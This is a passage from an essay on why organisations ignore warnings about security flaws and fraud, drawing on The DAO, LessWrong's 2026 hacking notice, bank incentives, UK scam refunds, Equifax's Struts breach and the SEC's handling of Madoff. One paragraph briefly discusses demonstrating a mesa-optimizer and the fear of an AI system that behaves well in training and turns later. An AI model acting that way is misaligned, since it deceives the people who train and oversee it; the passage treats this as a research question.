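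Slock.it had much the same trouble in June 2016, when it fixed the profits function and left the split function open. A demonstration aimed at the split function would have helped. But a tester who attacked only the profits function of a private copy would have stolen nothing, because there were no profits, and Slock.it would have felt even safer. *V2E* (2026), which describes a system for checking reported flaws in smart contracts, defines a harmful flaw as one that an attacker can trigger under real conditions and profit from. Slock.it considered whether an attacker could profit and got the wrong answer. A commenter on lc's post pointed out that a worked example can reveal a hole but can't show that there are none.

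Proofs of concept are also less informative than they used to be. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws published in 2025, but by the end of that year attackers had used only 1% of the year's roughly 48,000 registered flaws, or about 480. Even if all 480 had public exploits, so did about a fifth of the flaws that nobody attacked. An exploit was therefore at most five times as likely to exist for an attacked flaw as for an unattacked one. By Stephenson's formula, someone whose repair costs a tenth of the loss needs a signal that is about eleven times as likely for an attacked flaw to justify the repair. The ticketing company can act on a much weaker signal because its repair costs only 1.5% of the loss.

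One reason the signal is so weak is that much of the code doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly follow the announcement of any prominent flaw, and that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a repository because it contains no exploit code. A demonstration that somebody has run is better evidence, but running it takes work.

lc wanted the norm for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. As a first target lc suggested a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly a goal nobody meant to give it. Some of the replies accepted the principle and doubted that it would carry over. The easiest demonstrations would be toys whose relevance anyone could dispute, and the realistic ones might be dangerous to make. One commenter complained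 that only staff at a few companies had models strong enough to test. Another reply compared the existing demonstrations with what researchers feared. The systems in them behaved much the same in use as in training, and more varied training data would have cured them, whereas the fear was of a system that behaves well in training and turns later.

In a separate argument on the forum, one commenter distinguished two situations that the slogan conflates. It is fair to ask for an exploit when somebody claims that your program has a particular flaw. But a sceptic needs no exploit to doubt your claim to be 99.99999% sure that the program has no flaws, because so many people have said this about software and been wrong. The objection to applying the second argument to AI was that AI did not yet have a comparable history of failures.

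### LessWrong declines to act

LessWrong had to apply this reasoning to itself in April 2026. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, one of the site's administrators posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. The administrator listed what a thief could get, including private messages, unpublished drafts, email addresses and voting histories, and told users to change any password or key they had ever pasted into a draft or message. The administrator also wrote that the site had "no immediate plans to change anything."

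The administrator argues that L is small and C is large, but doesn't claim that an attack is unlikely, as the title makes clear. The site holds little that criminals can sell, most stolen databases never circulate freely, and a small team that runs its site like a young start-up often chooses speed over security. A full audit of the code wasn't yet cheap enough to be worthwhile. A footnote adds that, in line with the proof-of-concept norm, the team probably won't answer unsolicited reports of flaws unless they include a clear way to reproduce the problem.

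This is a respectable way to turn down a warning, and far better than silence, because users can see the reasoning, argue with it and protect themselves. Gwern, a long-standing contributor, called the team's position too complacent, arguing that leaks are irreversible, that many people on the site now hold important jobs, and that the team could email everyone their old messages and then delete them. A member of the team put the chance of somebody publishing everyone's messages below 5% and found the plan too annoying for users. The two came close to a compromise in which the site would adopt Gwern's plan if messages began leaking from other platforms.

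That compromise means waiting for somebody else's incident. It works if attackers hit sites one after another, but works badly if they hit many at once, which the notice describes as possible. The notice also treats the cost of acting as the cost of an audit, though some precautions cost almost nothing. A commenter who had worked in information security recommended a setting that blocks third-party code less than about five days old, and guessed that it would stop 90% of attacks through such code. The refusal was also only partial, since the team said in the replies that it was already scanning its code with AI models and had found some vulnerabilities.

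### Proof from earlier cases

Mozilla's developers regularly fix crashes in the Firefox browser that show signs of memory corruption, meaning that the program has written data where it shouldn't. They publish these fixes as security updates even though nobody has shown them an attack. They presume that with enough effort somebody could use at least some of the crashes to run their own code on a user's computer, and they keep the details private until the fix is ready.

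A strict reading of "PoC or GTFO" makes Mozilla's developers look paranoid, and a LessWrong commenter offered them as a counterexample to the norm. The reply was that hackers have already built tens of thousands of serious exploits from very similar errors. Mozilla's base rate is therefore the one for memory corruption in browsers, which is much higher than 1.4%, and C is low because somebody has to fix the crash anyway. The filter is still sensible in this example, but it shouldn't require a new demonstration of every flaw. Proof that a type of error leads to theft can stand in for proof about a particular case, and Vessenes wanted programmers to read his post about reentrancy that way.

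Cryptographers went further with even less of a record. By 2006 they were holding a conference on codes that could withstand quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 × 5. They had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer would break the codes in common use, and good reason to start early, since replacing those codes everywhere takes many years.

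### When the proof comes too late

Waiting for a demonstration makes sense only if the demonstration comes before the loss and leaves time for repair. OpenEMR, a free system for medical records, shows how short that time can be. Its makers estimate that 100,000 providers use it, serving over 200 million patients. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR on 8 November 2026 and set up decoy machines running the software. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks began the next day and that attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours of publication. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks.

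The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps its own list of flaws with proven attacks. Garrity notes that the agency's latest directive recommends fixing some flaws within three days once there is evidence of exploitation. On 4 December none of the OpenEMR flaws was on the list, so a clinic that used it as a filter would still have been waiting.

Attackers targeted six of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws published that month. That is several times the overall rate of 1.4%, though the attacks hit decoys, not clinics. Content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws that Garrity counted. Anyone who runs the kinds of software that attackers favour should start from an estimate higher than 1.4%.

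Even a perfect demonstration on 10 June would have come too late for The DAO's members to vote their money out, but anyone could have tested the fund safely by attacking a private copy. Some systems can't be tested this way. Nobody can stage a trial run on the world's banks to learn whether depositors would panic, and a small model of a bank run shows little about a real one. People who expect irreversible harm from advanced AI put it in the same class. For such systems, only the loss itself would meet the filter's standard of proof, so people have to decide based on arguments, partial demonstrations and the record of similar failures.

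## The view that those who are warned do not bear the loss

One explanation of late action is that people want proof before they act to avoid a loss. Another is that the people who receive a warning often bear little of the loss. When their share, s, is small, they may fully believe the warning and still decide that the repair isn't worth the money. They then leave the flaw open until an incident, when customers, courts or regulators make them pay.

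### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does, and that trouble is likely wherever the party who could protect a system doesn't suffer when it fails.

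His main example is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. American banks suffered much less fraud. They spent less on security than European banks did, but they spent it more effectively.

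Those banks fit the complaint that people act only after incidents, but they may have learned nothing about p from the fraud. Many angry customers can bring in courts, newspapers and politicians, and so raise the bank's share of the loss, even if the bank already knew about the flaw.

Suppose an engineer warns two banks that thieves can copy cards at a certain model of cash machine. Each bank estimates a 10% chance of a wave of fraud in the coming year, with losses of £10 million, and new card readers would cost each of them £400,000. One bank has to refund every victim, while the other can refuse four claims out of five.

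| | Bank that pays the whole loss (s = 1) | Bank that pays a fifth (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the bank (p × s × L) | £1,000,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost of new card readers (C) | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Decision | Replace the readers | Leave them |
| Chance of fraud above which replacement pays | 4% | 20% |

The two banks agree about the flaw and the risk, but the bank that pays a fifth of the loss needs five times as high a chance of fraud before it acts. To an outsider, it looks like a careful sceptic waiting for a proof of concept. LessWrong's refusal to pay for a full security audit in April 2026 could also reflect either doubt about the risk or the fact that much of what a thief could take was its users' private messages. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when the bank's share of the loss, s, is very low. If it paid only 2%, it would need a 200% chance of fraud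 before acting, so no demonstration could persuade it. When people have seen a flaw work and could cheaply fix it but still do nothing, doubt about the flaw is a poor explanation.

Anderson's comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because it covers four countries whose banks differed in many ways besides who bore the burden of proof. A country that changed its rule would make a better test, and Britain has since changed its rule for a different kind of fraud.

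### Other reasons to leave a flaw alone

Firms that would bear the whole loss can still have good commercial reasons to ignore a warning. Software becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching is expensive, so the first product to become popular tends to keep the market. Delaying a release by a month to work on security may therefore cost a company far more than the month's wages, so C can be much larger than it looks. Anderson thought this explained the approach that critics blamed on Microsoft, "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and he called it rational. Tight security also makes work harder for the outside programmers a new platform has to attract.

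Buyers can't reward a vendor for security they can't see. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and when buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price drops to $1,000. A vendor who spends money on security is like the owner of a good car. Independent certification should help, but under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one.

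The manager who makes a company's decision has a personal s, which may be very different from the company's. Anderson wrote that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from famous suppliers because nobody gets fired for it. Spending on prevention is harder to defend. If the bank with s = 1 replaces its card readers, there is a 90% chance that no fraud would have happened that year, and the manager has to explain a £400,000 bill. Even if the new readers do prevent a fraud, nobody sees that they did.

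Some losses from insecure computers fall on people other than the owners. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers but not $1 to stop attackers from using those computers to flood Amazon with traffic. He proposed making the network operators whose customers send the traffic pay, since they could put pressure on those customers.

Incentives can also stop a warning from being sent. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a hole in Windows 2000. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese, and its head would get credit for every successful spying operation.

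### Rajan's warning about bankers' pay

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a famous warning about incentives in finance at the annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) agreed that new financial products had on balance made people much better off, but explained why they might also make a disaster more likely.

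Rajan's main concern was pay. In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers earned largely fixed salaries and feared a run by depositors, so they were cautious. The investment managers who had taken over much of their business earned more when returns were high and lost relatively little when returns were low, because good results attract new clients and dissatisfied clients are slow to leave. Clients and employers also judged these managers against their rivals. This rewarded managers for taking risks that clients couldn't see. The easiest risks to hide are those that pay a little in most years and lose a great deal in a rare bad one, which Rajan called tail risks.

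Suppose a fund manager sells insurance against a company's default. The fund collects $3 million a year, but there is a 4% chance each year that it must pay out $100 million, so on average it loses $1 million a year. The chance of getting through five years without a default is about 82%. If that happens, a manager who takes a fifth of each year's profit will have earned $3 million and have an excellent record. If the company defaults, the clients bear the loss, so a warning gives the manager very little reason to stop.

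Rajan reported that some insurers and pension funds were already selling guarantees of this kind. He also reported that hedge funds betting on small differences between bond prices never averaged a loss of more than 2.58% in any month between 1990 and 1997, but lost more than 6% in each of two successive months after Russia's default in 1998.

The second danger was herding, because a manager who buys the same overpriced assets as everyone else has an excuse when they fall. Banks were unlikely to restrain any of this, because they earned money by creating risks for others to buy and often kept the most volatile portion themselves. They had also come to depend on being able to trade easily, so in a crisis they might be unable to supply cash to everyone else. Rajan thought the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" was small but higher than before. His preferred remedy was to make managers keep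 some of their own money in the assets they managed, which amounts to raising s.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005). He argued that spreading risk among more investors had made the system more resilient, and pointed out that large falls in share prices and a rise in defaults between 2001 and 2003 had not cut off credit. He noted that most asset managers worked for institutions that expected to be in business for a long time and had no interest in short-run gains that endangered their reputations, so he expected those institutions to set pay sensibly. He also thought firms would easily evade any regulation of pay, and recalled that a 1993 tax change meant to restrain executives had pushed companies towards stock options, with bad results.

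The rest of the audience was divided. Kahn (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, the host bank's summary, records disagreement over whether markets had become riskier and scepticism from some participants about regulating managers' incentives. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was dismissive. The columnist Ben Chu, in *Last laugh for the luddite*, later judged that Rajan had been right.

The financial crisis of 2008 confirmed much of the paper. Banks turned out to hold large hidden risks, and they stopped lending to one another when markets froze. The insurer AIG had sold guarantees on mortgage securities and needed a government rescue. Agrawal (2025), in *Revisiting Jackson Hole lessons on finance*, judges that the unseen risks Rajan described did materialize. But Rajan had described a mechanism without giving a date, and a central banker who fully agreed with him would still have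 had to work out which firms to worry about.

The crisis gave less support to his explanation in terms of pay. The heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers owned very large amounts of their own firms' shares and lost most of that wealth when the firms collapsed. They had also taken out a great deal of money in earlier years, so their s was below 1, but far from zero. They probably misjudged the risk as well as passing it on. In his reply, Kohn also disagreed about p, since he thought the system had become safer. A low s may explain why bankers ignored the danger, but it doesn't obviously explain why their regulators did.

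### Britain makes the banks pay

If low s is the problem, moving the loss onto whoever could prevent it should change their behaviour without a new disaster. Britain tried this in October 2024, when it began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing when criminals collected money through their accounts, so their s for reimbursable losses rose from about 0 to 0.5.

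Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of the first year commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), puts the value of these scams at about 21% below its 2023 level. That is a fall of £73 million a year, against £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for the firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some of those didn't improve at all. One firm that had not previously refunded customers told the evaluators that the new exposure had prompted its chief executive to lead a review of its controls.

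Embarrassment had much less effect. The regulator had been publishing comparisons of firms' fraud records since October 2023, and most firms used them only to see how they compared with competitors. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the firms with poor results.

This evidence calls for caution because the rule covered every firm at once, which leaves no comparison group. The worst firms also had the most room to improve, and any that had a bad 2023 by chance would probably have improved without the rule. Some fraud moved elsewhere, since scams involving payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

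More recent figures are worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to this type of fraud rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and cases by 25%. The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a case when a bank closes it and includes payments abroad, so part of the rise may reflect old investment scams that victims were slow to notice. Those scams can't explain all of it, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. If purchase scams had not increased, the other cases would have had to nearly triple in a year. Fraudsters may have adapted by running more small scams, a change Frontier Economics had already begun to see in 2025.

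UK Finance, which represents the banks, now wants stronger duties on technology and telecommunications companies, because 58% of cases begin online and 16% over phone networks. It is applying Anderson's argument about banks to those companies.

A refund lowers the customer's share of the loss, so customers might take less care. The PSR (2026) has seen no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious. But Frontier Economics cites survey evidence that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, and those who didn't know about it couldn't have become less careful because of it.

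In the United States, by contrast, Pape (2026) reports in *GOP fraud plan* that the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined to move losses from authorised scams onto banks. For this kind of fraud, the two countries have swapped positions since Anderson's comparison.

The British case is good evidence that s matters. Firms began to act during 2024, before the rule took effect. But they were already seeing tens of thousands of scam payments a month, so nobody needed to persuade them that the harm was real. It is harder to predict how firms would respond to liability for a failure that had never happened.

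### Laws that require firms to report breaches

American states tried an indirect way of making companies bear more of the loss. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell customers when someone had gained unauthorised access to their personal data, and all the other states eventually copied it. Lawmakers hoped that customers would take precautions and that companies would improve their security to avoid the shame.

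California's data breach disclosure law seems to have had only a small effect on companies. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, used archived web pages to work out which version of web server software 213,810 companies were running each month. He found that firms with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. The law led firms based in California to run software that was only 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or roughly ten days. The true effect may be larger, because the law also covered firms elsewhere with Californian customers, and those firms were in his comparison group.

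One reason may be that customers don't punish companies that lose their data. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that thieves had been collecting card numbers from the tills of Home Depot, an American home improvement chain. They took 56 million. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 of its stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles, where angry customers could easily switch, with 114 that didn't. They found no difference in sales. Their sales estimate is also consistent with a fall of 15%, but their more precise count of visits makes a drop in visits of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot had warned investors about legal and repair costs without mentioning lost customers. Its customers could at least have gone to Lowe's, whereas many of the people whose records leaked from the credit bureau Equifax had never chosen to deal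 with it.

Firms do respond when a law offers them a specific exemption. Murciano-Goroff cites work by Miller and Tucker showing that firms encrypted more of their data in states whose laws exempted lost data if it was encrypted. The laws may have helped consumers more directly. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses federal complaint data, and Murciano-Goroff reports its result as an average fall in identity theft of 6.1%. People watching their accounts more closely could explain the fall. Kesari (2024) concludes that a federal law that only copied the usual state requirements would probably add nothing.

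Larger penalties might do more. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, describes research in which American firms subject to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, became less likely to report a breach once enforcement began. The researchers suggest this was because the firms spent more on security. But heavy fines also give firms a reason not to report breaches, and a count of reported breaches can't distinguish fewer breaches from less reporting.

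### Cases that a low share cannot explain

The DAO's investors were told about weaknesses in a fund that held their own money. Their average stake was about $6,600, so no single investor had much reason to pay for a proper review of the code, which would mostly have protected other people. Selling, however, cost little and protected the seller, so s was 1 for that decision, yet investors did not rush to sell until the thief struck. Slock.it's assurance that no money was at risk explains this better than the view that those who are warned do not bear the loss. Bernard Madoff's clients also had their own savings at stake.

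Other people act even though they would lose nothing by not acting. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so a volunteer who maintains a free program owes nothing to users who lose money through it. Maintainers have still fixed hundreds of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and the lead developer of curl spent hours on findings that mostly came to nothing. Under the decision rule, someone whose s is 0 would never fix anything.

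These maintainers probably care about their users and their reputations, and one could count that as part of s. But doing so makes the explanation much harder to test, because almost any decision then fits some value of s. The British refund rule is useful evidence because the regulator changed s by a known amount, on a known date, for reasons unrelated to how much any particular bank cared.

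## The view that warnings are lost inside organisations

The ticketing company bore only a fifth of the loss, but it also never answered the engineer's email. According to the third explanation of late action, most warnings fail this way. One person knows about the danger and another could remove it, but the knowledge never reaches the second person or arrives in a form they can't use.

An organisation can lose nearly half its warnings even when everyone who handles them is fairly reliable. Suppose six people must each handle a warning properly, one for each step from sending it to installing the fix, and each does so nine times in ten. The warning then gets through about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A second, independent route with the same odds would raise that to 78%.

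### How organisations miss what they know

In the classic study of this problem, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined how Japan's attack in December 1941 could surprise a government that was reading Japan's diplomatic codes. She argued that the useful pieces of information, which she called signals, were buried in a much larger mass of irrelevant ones, which she called noise. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor, and American codebreakers had read the message by October. But Tokyo was asking other consulates about ships too, and most of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, so the request looked like routine spying.

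In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), a study of British accidents, the sociologist Barry Turner argued that a disaster usually has an "incubation period", in which facts that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard pile up without anyone putting them together. In October 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The National Coal Board had been tipping the waste over a spring. Other tips nearby had slipped before, and the local council had written to the board in 1963 about the danger to the school below. The board had elaborate safety rules for work underground but almost none for tips, so nobody was responsible for putting these facts together.

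People can also notice a danger sign and get used to it. Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design made no allowance for damage from hot gas. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They analysed the damage and decided that the remaining safety margin was enough, and the flights continued. Each safe return made a little more damage seem acceptable. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed on Challenger and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan stressed that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules for accepting a risk.

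Richard Betts, a political scientist, was the most pessimistic of the four about remedies. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he argued that evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, so leaders interpret it according to what they already expect. In the spring of 1973 Israel mobilised troops against an Egyptian attack that never came. When similar signs appeared that October, its leaders discounted them until a few hours before the war began. Betts thought that the worst mistakes were usually made by leaders who had received the warning, and that better procedures could not make the evidence less ambiguous.

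### Equifax and the Struts notice

Equifax is one of the three big American credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and sell reports on them. In 2017 intruders copied the personal records of more than 145 million Americans through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building websites. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what the company did with the warning about the flaw in *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*.

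| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Equifax's security staff receive a US government notice about Struts |
| 9 March | They email it to more than 400 colleagues |
| 14 March | They install rules that block attacks on the flaw, and block many the same day |
| 16 March | They present the flaw at a monthly meeting on threats |
| 13 May | Intruders get in through an unpatched copy of Struts |
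| 29 July | Staff renew an expired certificate and notice suspicious traffic |
| 30 July | Equifax takes the affected website offline |
| Early August | Staff install the patch |
| 7 September | Equifax tells the public |

Equifax could hardly have received a much better warning. The Department of Homeland Security sent it, identified the software and said which releases to install. Government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. A researcher had published attack code that worked almost every time in tests by the security firm Mandiant. Equifax's staff believed the warning and classed the flaw as critical, and company policy required them to patch critical flaws within 48 hours.

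On 9 March the notice did not reach the developer who needed it. This developer knew that Struts ran the company's dispute portal, a website where consumers contest errors in their credit reports, but wasn't on the email list. A manager higher up the same chain was on the list and didn't forward the message. Developers were also supposed to sign up for security notices from the makers of the software they used, but this one had not signed up for Apache's. Only one of the 400 recipients replied, an employee in Spain who wanted to check that his office's two versions of Struts were safe. This flaw didn't affect them, but both were so old that they had other unrepaired flaws.

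As a second route, Equifax's security team scanned the network for vulnerable copies of Struts. It found none, although one was running on the portal, and the company had no complete software inventory to check this result against. A second route helps much less when it can fail for the same reason as the first. Both of these depended on knowing where Equifax used Struts, and the developer who knew was not included in the discussion.

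The clean scan made matters worse, because the security team took a clean scan to mean that somebody had installed the patch or that there had been nothing to fix. Equifax's own auditors had criticised this arrangement in 2015 as an "honor system". The slides for the March meeting included instructions for upgrading Struts, the April slides mentioned Struts without the instructions, and the July slides did not mention it. None of the five senior security managers whom the subcommittee asked could recall attending the March meeting. The chief information officer, whose department installed patches, said he had never heard about the flaw, and described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him.

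Once inside, the intruders found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to open other databases. They went undetected for 78 days because the equipment that inspected the portal's traffic could not decrypt it with an expired certificate. The Senate subcommittee says the certificate expired in November 2016, eight months before staff renewed it, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months. Staff renewed it on 29 July as part of an unrelated clean-up and almost immediately saw traffic to an address in China.

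### Why the notice got stuck

The number of warnings does not seem to explain why Equifax failed to act on the one about Struts. The national vulnerability database rated 2,165 flaws critical in 2017, nearly six a day, but Equifax's security team had already sorted them. It sent special alerts like the one on Struts only once every month or two, and the team's former director told the subcommittee that people were usually good at patching those flaws within 48 hours.

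Vaughan's account fits better, because overdue patches had become normal at Equifax. The 2015 audit had found more than 8,500 flaws still open over 90 days after they should have been patched, more than 1,000 of them on systems that outsiders could reach. Equifax never repeated the audit. The subcommittee found no employee who had faced consequences for breaking the company's security policies. In February 2017 an analyst in Canada proposed connecting the scanning to the patching, checking that staff followed the patching policy and bringing in a better scanner. Equifax never formally adopted her project. It had already approved a new scanner, but did not start using it on outward-facing systems until June or July, after the intruders had arrived.

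The two other views don't explain this case well. Equifax was already blocking real attacks on 14 March, so it wasn't waiting for proof. A low s also doesn't explain why TransUnion and Experian, the other two big bureaus, responded differently to the same notice. All three sell much the same product, and the people in their files can't easily take their records elsewhere, so their share of any loss should have been similar. TransUnion began patching within days. Experian hired a security firm that month to look for Struts, found one vulnerable server and took it offline. Both companies kept an inventory, scanned more often than Equifax and used software to confirm that patches had been installed.

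The comparison covers three companies, and the subcommittee found no sign that anyone attacked the other two through Struts, so nobody knows how well their repairs would have held. A low s may also explain why Equifax went so long without an inventory. Equifax told the subcommittee that it had left its network undivided for efficiency, and this let the intruders move from the portal to other databases. A firm that expected to pay for every stolen record might have chosen differently. The House committee described what went wrong in 2017 as an "execution gap" between writing policy and carrying it out.

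### Markopolos writes to the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known Wall Street trading firm and a secretive investment business that reported steady profits year after year. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had been receiving warnings for sixteen years.

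The most detailed warning about Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, who managed investments at Rampart, a Boston firm. Rampart wanted to compete with Madoff and asked Markopolos to copy Madoff's strategy. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (Markopolos, 2009), he told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes and had proved it to his own satisfaction in under four hours.

Madoff claimed to buy shares in 30 to 35 large American companies that together tracked an index of 100. He said he then sold call options on the index, which bring in cash but limit the gain if prices rise, and bought put options, which cost money but limit the loss if prices fall. A fund run this way should broadly follow the market. Markopolos expected its correlation with the market to be between 30% and 60%, but found 6%. Madoff had reported a loss in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 index of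 American shares had fallen in 28. Markopolos also looked up the index options in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that too few existed for a fund of Madoff's size to run the strategy.

The options count is the most damaging of these. A brilliant investor might conceivably lose money in only three months out of 87, but he could not buy options that nobody had sold. Staff at another investment firm considered whether Madoff traded privately with banks instead of on the exchange, which could have explained the count, but they could not conceive of anyone who would take the other side of private trades that large. SEC examiners came across their internal emails about this in 2004.

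Markopolos took eight pages to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000. He proposed two explanations, either a Ponzi scheme or "front-running", illegally trading ahead of customers' orders at Madoff's brokerage. He met the regional director of enforcement and came away convinced that the man had understood none of it. Ed Manion, an SEC official in Boston, did understand and urged him to keep trying. Markopolos sent an expanded version in 2001 and a third in the autumn of 2005. The New York office, which had to act on them, did not contact him after either of the first two. The opening of the 2005 memo, which Knab (2008) reprinted in *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)*, dates the first approach to May 1999, but according to his own testimony he had not yet begun looking at Madoff then.

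Markopolos's 2005 memo, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags. By then he thought a Ponzi scheme "highly likely", because the fund had grown so large that Madoff's brokerage customers would have noticed front-running on the scale needed to produce its returns. Markopolos also questioned Madoff's behaviour. Madoff was in effect paying investors far more for their money than he would have paid to borrow it, and Markopolos suggested that he couldn't survive the checks that ordinary lenders make. Madoff also avoided publicity, which is odd for a manager with the best record in the business.

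Parts of the memo Markopolos sent the SEC were weaker. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that the documents ranged from detailed calculations to "little more than rumor or innuendo".

He also tried to head off suspicion about his motives. Skinner (2008) reprints a passage in which Markopolos explained that no reward was due for exposing a Ponzi scheme and that he was reporting it "because it's the right thing to do". Even so, an SEC staff member in New York wrote in an email that November that Markopolos wanted to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud, was "on a fishing expedition", and lacked the SEC's detailed knowledge of Madoff's operations (SEC, *Exhibit 0289*).

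### What the inspector general found

After Madoff confessed, the SEC's chairman asked its inspector general, David Kotz, to investigate what had happened there. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people, and he summarised the results for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). Between June 1992 and December 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff, counting Markopolos's three submissions as one, and it knew of two sceptical articles from 2001. It carried out three examinations and two investigations. It did not confirm Madoff's trades with an independent third party in any of them, a step Kotz's experts called the most critical in checking for a Ponzi scheme.

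Staff came close several times.

| Inquiry | Independent check available | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Records of shareholdings at the central depository | Took copies from Madoff instead of asking the depository |
| First of two examinations, 2004–05 | Trading data from the NASD, the brokers' own regulatory body | Drafted a letter and never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
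| Second of two examinations, 2004–05 | Records of the firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Asked, learned that there had been no activity, and did not follow up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | The NASD's record of his options on a given date | Asked, learned that he held none, and did not follow up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | The European banks he said he traded with | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

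Two of these inquiries produced an answer that should have ended the scheme. In the second examination, the assistant director who received the reply didn't share it with the examiners doing the work. That warning was lost inside the organisation, but elsewhere the same people had the evidence and didn't see what it meant. The 2006 investigation began with Markopolos's memo, and its relatively inexperienced staff doubted him almost from the start. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They caught Madoff in lies but accepted his explanations, and they turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. Kotz found no sign that personal or financial ties to the Madoff family had influenced any of this.

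The two examinations of 2004 and 2005 come closer to Wohlstetter's picture, since different offices held different pieces. One office was following up a hedge fund manager's complaint and the other the internal emails. Neither knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it. A rough calculation illustrates the cost. Suppose one fund manager in a thousand is running a Ponzi scheme, and a careful complaint is ten times as likely about a crook as about an honest manager. After one complaint, the chance that the manager is a crook is about 1%. After three independent ones it is about 50%. The SEC had the manager's complaint, the emails and Markopolos's analysis by 2005, and each team was treating its own as if it were the only one. (The true figure would be lower than 50%, because all three complaints relied partly on the same published returns.)

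Even a 1% chance of fraud should have been enough to justify a letter to the NASD. In a later email to another SEC official (in the SEC's *Exhibit 0398*), Markopolos described the scheme as a $30 billion fraud. Suppose that writing to the NASD and reading the reply would have cost $100,000 in staff time, and that stopping Madoff would have saved investors only a tenth of his figure, or $3 billion. The check would then have been worth making if the chance of fraud was above one in 30,000. Staff seem to have weighed the work against their other work rather than against the possible loss.

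The failed inquiries also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. Those investors would have been better off if the SEC had not examined him at all.

### Losing a warning and disbelieving it

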